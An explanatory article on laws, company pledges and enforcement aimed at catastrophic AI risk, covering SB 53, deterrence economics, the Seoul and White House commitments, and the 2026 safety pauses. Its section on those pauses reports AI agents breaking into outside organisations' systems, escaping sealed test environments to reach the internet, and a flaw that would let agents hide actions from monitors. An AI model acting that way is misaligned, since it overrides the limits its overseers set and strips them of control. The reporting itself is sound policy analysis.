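# Rules on catastrophic and existential AI risk, and how far they have been enforced

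## What counts as a rule against catastrophic AI risk, and as enforcement

Rules on catastrophic AI risk are laws, government orders and company promises meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing mass death, enormous economic damage or a permanent loss of human control. Most of them date from 2023 or later, and they affect a handful of companies, since few can afford to build the most capable systems. They are harder to judge than a speed limit, which anyone can see being enforced because police write tickets every day. A rule against an AI-assisted epidemic may produce no visible evidence for a decade, whether or not it works.

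### Terms

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or injures people on a mass scale or does billions of dollars in damage. *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the AI model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, used 100 people instead of 50. A later Assembly analysis adds that the harm must arise from a single incident, and that only certain kinds of incident count. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, these include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or murders that a model commits autonomously.

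Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. California's threshold does not separate it from a bad industrial accident, since an event that killed 51 people would meet the threshold just as one that killed everyone would. Existential risk enters the law mainly through loss of control, which means an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists evading the control of a developer or user among the dangers the law covers. Evasion counts only if it leads to the deaths or the damage.

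Rules that reduce the risk of catastrophe may also reduce the risk of extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that they should, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. That seems right for shared causes such as careless testing. It is less clear for a system that behaves well until it is capable enough not to, because no smaller disaster would come first as a warning.

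A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Compute is a rough measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it in advance.

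In a safety framework, a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Some companies publish one as a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal sanction of its own. A framework can also fall under a binding rule, a duty whose breach a public authority or court can sanction. The California Legislature's digest of SB 53 describes one such rule, which requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, implement it and publish it on its website.

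### From duty to sanction

A rule can make a company act against its own wishes only if five things are in place. First, the rule must state a duty clearly enough that someone can tell compliance from breach. "Publish a framework and follow it" meets that test better than "take reasonable care". Second, a trigger must bring the duty into play, such as a model crossing a compute threshold or a serious accident. Third, someone outside the company must detect the breach, whether through an inspection, an employee who speaks up, or an incident report (a notice of a serious safety event that a developer must send to an authority within a set time). Fourth, an authority or court must find that the facts amount to a breach. Fifth, the company must face a sanction that leaves it worse off.

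Enforcement requires a clear duty, a way to detect violations, legal findings and sanctions, and if one is missing, the others don't work. A large fine has little effect if nobody can see inside the company, and good inspectors achieve little if the duty is so loose that any conduct satisfies it. Voluntary commitments by definition lack legal findings and sanctions, and often nobody outside the company can tell when they are broken.

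Authorities can go to different lengths along this chain. Five enforcement levels make cases comparable across countries and kinds of rule:

1. Request for information. An official puts questions to a company, which may decline to answer.
2. Formal investigation or compulsory demand. The authority opens a case, or uses a legal power such as a subpoena to obtain documents or testimony.
3. Finding of breach or binding order. An authority or court decides that the company broke the rule, or orders it to do or stop something.
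4. Penalty or withdrawal from the market. The company pays, or its product comes off sale.
5. Documented change of conduct that resulted. There is evidence that the company now behaves differently because of what the authority did.

Level 5 requires evidence linking a company's change in practice to an authority's act, because companies revise their practices for many other reasons. It does not require a penalty, since a single letter may be enough to change a company's practices and a fine may not be. A private lawsuit counts on the scale only when a court rules, because a plaintiff, not an authority, files it.

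### What an empty record can mean

Many of these rules have no enforcement record at all, and four explanations fit that fact.

The rule may not be in force yet, which a calendar settles.

If a rule has never been enforced, everyone may be complying with it. The economist Steven Shavell shows in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that a perfectly functioning negligence rule, under which a party pays for harm only if it took less than due care, produces no findings of liability, because everybody takes due care to avoid paying. A rule that works this well would therefore leave no enforcement record, but anyone who claims such success needs other evidence, such as audits that found the safeguards in place.

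The rule may never have been triggered, because no model crossed the threshold or no reportable incident took place.

Companies may also have broken the rule without anyone noticing, or the authority may have noticed and not acted. The sign of this is a breach that is revealed by a leak, an outside researcher or an accident and gets no official response.

Where the trigger depends on a company's own report, the last two explanations are very hard to tell apart, because outsiders see the same thing whether the company hid an incident or had none.

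### When a fine deters

Economists reduce the question of compliance to one inequality. Let c be what it costs a company to comply, p the chance that a breach ends in a sanction, and F the size of that sanction. A company that cares only about money complies if

c < p × F.

The value of p depends on each step from duty to sanction. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, and the authority pursues four-fifths of those and wins half of the cases it pursues, then p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2.

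An authority can in principle make up for a low chance of catching violators (p) with a high fine (F). The entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, explains that raising the fine lets an authority spend less on catching people without weakening deterrence. It also gives a reason for restraint, because rare, heavy fines impose risk on people who dislike it. A more practical obstacle for AI rules is that legislators often limit F in the statute. California caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, while the European Union's maximum fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover.

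In an invented example, a safeguard costs a company $50 million a year. If the company leaves it out, it has a 0.2 chance of being fined $1 million, so the expected fine is $0.2 million and breaking the rule saves an expected $49.8 million. At that chance of a sanction, the fine would have to exceed $250 million before compliance became cheaper. An authority that could fine each violation separately would need more than 250 violations in one case to reach that amount. Better detection would not make a $1 million fine sufficient, because even if every breach led to a sanction, the company would lose only a fiftieth of what it saved.

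### The judgment-proof firm

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which in a catastrophe could far exceed any fine for breaking a rule. Even so, liability may not deter a company that a fine fails to deter, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 therefore treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what a court awards against it.

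Let x be what a firm spends on care and a(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. Let h be the harm from an accident and y the firm's assets. The best x for society minimises x + a(x)h. Under strict liability, a firm is liable for all the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so a rich enough firm minimises the same sum. Once h is larger than y, the firm minimises x + a(x)y instead. The best level of care for society is where −a′(x)h = 1, the point at which one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The firm stops earlier, at −a′(x)y = 1, because it counts only the part of the harm it could pay for. Shavell also concludes that such a firm takes up dangerous activities too readily. His 1986 example was a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage.

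In an extension of the invented example, the $50 million safeguard removes a 0.1% yearly chance of $100 billion in harm, so it is worth $100 million a year to society, twice its cost. But a firm with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion, so the safeguard saves it only 0.1% of that, or $20 million, in expected liability. Even with the expected fine of $0.2 million added, the firm comes out almost $30 million ahead by going without the safeguard. Liability alone would make the safeguard worth buying only if the firm's assets exceeded $50 billion.

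Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because taking due care removes a firm's liability instead of only making it less likely. Suppose the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.3% without the safeguard and 0.2% with it, and that courts would regard the safeguard as due care. Under strict liability, the firm saves the same $20 million as before. Under negligence, it goes from a 0.3% chance of losing everything to no liability, which is worth $60 million, so it buys the safeguard. This result relies on courts knowing what due care is for a technology whose makers disagree about what due care requires.

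Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, examined which AI companies would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay, if they faced a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. Smaller start-ups plausibly could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. His figures are from mid-2025, and revenue at both companies has multiplied since, but ability to pay depends more on the size of the harm than on which year's accounts are used. The largest developers can pay $1 billion, California's threshold, but some cannot pay $100 billion. No company could cover the damages for extinction, and no claimant would remain to sue.

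### Why regulate before the harm

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors for choosing between liability after harm and regulation before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, some of these factors favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Liability is also cheaper to run when disasters are rare, because courts have work only after harm occurs. Injurers' inability to pay favours regulation, as does their chance of escaping suit, because victims may struggle to trace harm through a model, its developer and whoever misused it.

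The strongest argument for prior rules in the catastrophic case is timing. Shavell (2012) observes that authorities ordinarily check compliance with a regulation whether or not anyone has been harmed, while courts examine negligence only after harm. In the invented example, the firm pays liability only if the disaster that the safeguard would have prevented occurs, which happens in one year in a thousand. A regulator who sanctions one breach in five can get the firm to install the safeguard with a fine just over $250 million, which the firm can pay. If the firm also expects to be liable for harm, a fine just over $150 million is enough.

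That last figure illustrates the conclusion of *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) that liability and regulation each fall short alone, and that using them together is generally better. Regulators make mistakes because they lack knowledge, and a firm that obeys the rules still does not pay for the remaining risk. A tax equal to the expected harm would fix the second problem. The firm in the example could easily afford a tax of $100 million a year, and would buy the safeguard to avoid it. But to set the tax, the state would have to know that the yearly chance of harm is 0.1% and not 0.01%, and nobody knows that probability for advanced AI.

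Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, and that safety standards set in advance can reduce this effect if firms that meet them face smaller penalties or none. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues, by contrast, that AI governance already leans too far towards prevention. Some harms emerge only once people use a system, and scholars have given much less attention to who should compensate the victims. This objection has force for ordinary injuries but little for harms so large that nobody could pay for them.

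### What the inequality leaves out

The model assumes that a company aims only to increase its money, but real companies can lose more than a fine or their present assets. Trout himself criticises the standard account for ignoring future profits and the privileges a firm forfeits in bankruptcy. A company may also lose its licence. A nuclear regulator can shut a plant whose operator breaks the rules, and the lost income may far exceed any fine. If a breach in the example also led to a suspension that cost the company $1 billion in sales, the expected loss would be about $200 million and the company would comply, even with the fine still at $1 million. Damage to reputation can deter a breach in the same way, though no authority controls its size.

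Managers can also face personal sanctions. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for holding executives personally liable because lawsuits take years and are likely to end in fines too small to matter to these companies. Shavell similarly argues that prison can deter people when the threat of losing their assets does not, though he adds that it is costly to impose.

Insurance can make firms more or less careful. A firm that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to buy full cover, because much of the premium would go on losses it would never bear. Governments can make cover compulsory or require firms to hold a minimum of assets. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe what the firm does and to weaken it when they cannot, while asset requirements may shut out firms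 that ought to operate. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict liability up to a cap for AI developers, modeled on nuclear power. It responds to the worry that a cap encourages carelessness by arguing that a company's solvency already limits what it pays.

Trout has since come to doubt that inability to pay is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident. He gives more weight to other pressures, including the race for market share. A race raises c in the inequality, because a safeguard that costs $50 million to build may cost far more if it delays a model by three months while a competitor releases one.

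## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

AI companies started making public safety promises before any legislature had passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. Companies still face no legal penalty for breaking most of those promises. They have nevertheless kept some to their own disadvantage, perhaps because they fear for their reputation, hope to prevent legislation, or still have the worry that led them to make the promises.

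### Three rounds of promises

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July, for a total of 16. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The remaining promises included labelling AI-generated content and reporting what models can and cannot do. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of mid-2023. The companies set no deadlines, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept their promises.

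The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies signed at first and four later, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, defining the threshold at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. But each company sets its own threshold and can change it without breaking the commitments. The signatories also agreed to explain what part outsiders play in their risk assessments, but they did not give any outsider a right to inspect.

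On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

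The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that the six signatories promised. Each company will monitor its models, in training and in use, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, as will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

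That at least puts an auditor in a position to detect a breach, which the earlier commitments did not, but the company chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. Trump called the document "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as telling companies to police themselves.

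The signatories did not set dates until 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same January date. A timetable for a voluntary promise reaches none of the five enforcement levels, but it lets outsiders see whether a company is late.

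### How the early promises scored

Governments have not checked whether companies kept their commitments, but researchers have tried to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public disclosures to score the 16 companies of the 2023 round on a rubric based on their eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. The average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

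A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Some of the eleven companies may guard their weights well and have good reason to keep the details from thieves. But nobody outside could tell, which the study treats as a flaw in how the White House set up the commitments. The White House created no means of monitoring them or of telling the public what companies had done, and the wording was often too vague for a company to know what would satisfy it.

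The frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul are easier to grade because they are public. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall came from practices that no company had adopted. Hardly any companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capability at which they would pause development, although the Seoul commitments were about thresholds of this kind.

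The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded eight companies in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the rest got around a D. No company got better than a D for preparing for existential risk. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but a panel of outside experts did the grading, and the ranking broadly agrees with the scores for the frameworks.

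These scores all predate the incidents of 2026, Anthropic's rewrite of its framework and the first promise of an external auditor. They also date from a time when frameworks were not binding. California has since made large developers' published frameworks enforceable against them, which is the basis of a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for similar documents.

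### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

A dispute over a Google model exposed a gap in the Seoul text that the scores do not reflect. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document reporting how the developer tested the model and what it found. Google published a six-page card three weeks later, but critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

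Google had said in April that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. In reply to the letter, Google said that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous safety checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Google's defence holds only if the duty to report starts when a company declares a product finished, because Google reported before that point but three weeks after members of the public could use the model. Counting from public access fits the purpose better, since labelling a model experimental does nothing to stop misuse. But the signatories in Seoul had promised openness without setting a deadline for publishing each model's results or naming anyone to settle disagreements. The parliamentarians could complain and Google could disagree,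 but there was no further procedure for resolving the dispute.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the first safety framework of its kind, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. Keeping this promise could have required the company to stop work on a model, which is very expensive. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead offered roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

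Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping the company's training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic argues more broadly in the policy that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

This argument has some merit, because a pause by one of several companies delays a dangerous capability only by that company's lead, which may be a few weeks. But the argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge anyway. The main difference by 2026 was that stopping would cost far more. The new condition is also hard to meet, because companies in a close race seldom have a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges whether it has one.

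Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had read a draft and worried that removing fixed thresholds could let danger build up gradually, with no single moment that would alert anyone. The publication *Transformer* headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses", which proved premature because Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work within about six months.

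### The pauses of 2026

During testing in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tightened controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, for models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

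Anthropic's Claude models reached real organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, the company disclosed that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. About a week later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do in internal tests.

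OpenAI has since resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models restarted on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

During the pause, OpenAI had set teams of its own agents to break out of their isolated environments. The agents succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired what they found. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

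OpenAI resumed training on the condition that it happens offline, so agents now practise on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards. Cutting the connection is a substantial measure that outsiders could in principle verify, but OpenAI will decide for itself which safeguards are sufficient to restore it.

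Nobody independent had confirmed the repairs to OpenAI's wider systems either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

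### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies promised this kind of verification in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly pledged to do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access".

Until then, companies had allowed outside testing at their own discretion. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and asked for formal arrangements with commitments on access. METR had more access by 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. It received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. But it was examining a report that Anthropic had already written, whereas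 an embedded evaluator can look for problems that the company has missed or left out.

Anthropic named Accenture, the consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly, and that it and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may technically meet these criteria, since it is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose the partnership if it published something damaging.

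METR has no such partnership. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* sets out the terms. Six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic employees may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information only in narrow categories defined in advance.

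OpenAI took a month longer, and its arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and whether anyone would notice if a model reasoned about doing so. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

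The nonprofit Transluce described the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of records from past training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for further access. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

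These terms are weakest on publication. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models. The model that got onto the internet in September was a research model, so if Transluce found the same tendency in another unreleased model, the public would not learn of it from the report, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it receives the unredacted version. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But both organisations secured the right to explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding unnoticed.

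Critics compared these arrangements with what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce has an agreement in principle for a broader assessment in early 2027.

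OpenAI's dismissal of three employees that autumn made the restrictions look worse. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes this account and says the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, access to a company is less useful to evaluators when its staff are afraid to speak.

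Anthropic has largely kept Amodei's promise, at least with METR, but OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's. OpenAI presented its programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz observes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI signed the accord two weeks after Altman made that stronger pledge. The accord commits the company only to a partnership with an independent auditor or evaluator, which four pilots plausibly satisfy, so OpenAI could cite the accord instead of the pledge.

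### Why the companies stopped

On one reading, voluntary rules worked in 2026. Two companies in fierce competition interrupted valuable work, and one of them shelved a flagship release, without an order from any authority. On the opposite reading, companies acted only when a public scandal left them little choice, and they paused and resumed work as they pleased.

The August pauses followed public embarrassment, but in two other cases OpenAI acted on information that outsiders did not have. Its September pause lasted eleven days, which puts its start around 20 September, several days before the company told the public what had happened. The reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a poor result in internal tests, which OpenAI could have kept to itself. In both cases the company was under heavy scrutiny and another incident would probably have been ruinous, so it may have acted out of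 fear of a future scandal.

It is harder to show that written promises made the difference. The best evidence that they did is the pause of 7 August. OpenAI had said in the 2025 version of its framework that it would halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it restricted work on Astra once it could not rule out that level. The restriction was partial, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but its conduct resembled the promise. Anthropic, however, paused some of its training that summer even though it had given up its pause pledge in February, so a pledge is not necessary for a company to pause.

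Some kinds of outside pressure explain more. OpenAI wrote only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes it as admitting that politics forced its decision about the assessors. California's lawsuit against the company, filed the same week, cannot have prompted the programme, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts. The federal government was not threatening much either. Trump had praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and the accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

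The sceptics are right that OpenAI controlled the pauses. It decided when they began, how long they lasted and what would count as safe enough to end them. METR and Redwood could report weaknesses but could not keep training stopped while they checked the repairs. The pauses were also short, which limited their cost. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, and it is the best evidence that a company will hold back a product on safety grounds when the law does not require it. It does not show what OpenAI would have done if a competitor had been about to release a better model.

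## United States federal rules: a repealed reporting order and chip export controls

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required AI developers to report on the safety of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was in charge of the reports, and it also controls exports of advanced AI chips. The reporting requirement led to no known penalties, while the chip controls have led to guilty pleas and at least one prison sentence.

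### The reporting order

An executive order binds private companies only if it draws on a power that Congress has granted. Section 4.2 of the AI order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticised this choice because the worries behind the order included job losses and discrimination by algorithms, which have little to do with defence. That fairly describes the order as a whole, but section 4.2 was much narrower.

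The reporting requirement applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still met the definition, which makes sense because users sometimes get around safeguards.

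Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and computing power of those clusters. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. The government could therefore identify who was able to train a reportable model, even if they had not yet started.

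Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what they had done in response. Until there was official guidance on testing, this covered any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run those tests, so during that period a company that tested less had less to report. Nor did it require a company to stop work if a model failed a test.

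The public knows little about what the government received. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel developers to report, and BIS ran a pilot survey that year. The Commerce Department did not publish who answered or what they reported.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published that September, then proposed collecting the reports every quarter. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary, companies would have described their plans for the following six months and then answered follow-up questions. The proposal kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

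The proposal would have required covered companies with no relevant activity to confirm this every quarter, according to the entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. This was a way to distinguish companies with nothing to report from those hiding something, since a false confirmation would be on record and an investigator could later compare it with electricity bills or a former employee's account.

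BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

If the White House did compel companies to answer, as it said, the reporting duty reached enforcement level 2, a compulsory demand. The penalty was weak: under the Defense Production Act, wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. That might still have been enough in most cases, because filling in a survey takes a large developer almost no effort. It would have been less reliable when a company wanted to hide a bad test result, but the order did not last long enough to test this.

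Its nearest successor is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which provides for voluntary early access to advanced models so that the government can examine them. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the order rules out licensing or any requirement to clear a model before release, and that it gives the government less time with each model than the 90 days in an earlier outline. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Trump had signed an order in December 2025 aimed at stopping states from regulating AI.

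### What the chip rules control

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can list a product and forbid anyone to send it to certain countries or buyers without a licence. The restriction still applies after the product leaves the United States, so it also covers a company in Malaysia that resells American servers to China. BIS reviews some licence applications case by case. It reviews others under a "presumption of denial" and refuses nearly all of those. Wilfully exporting without a required licence is a crime.

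BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which many companies use to train AI models, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

The first controls date from 7 October 2022. They covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection speed criterion. The amended controls covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker chips with high performance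 for their area.

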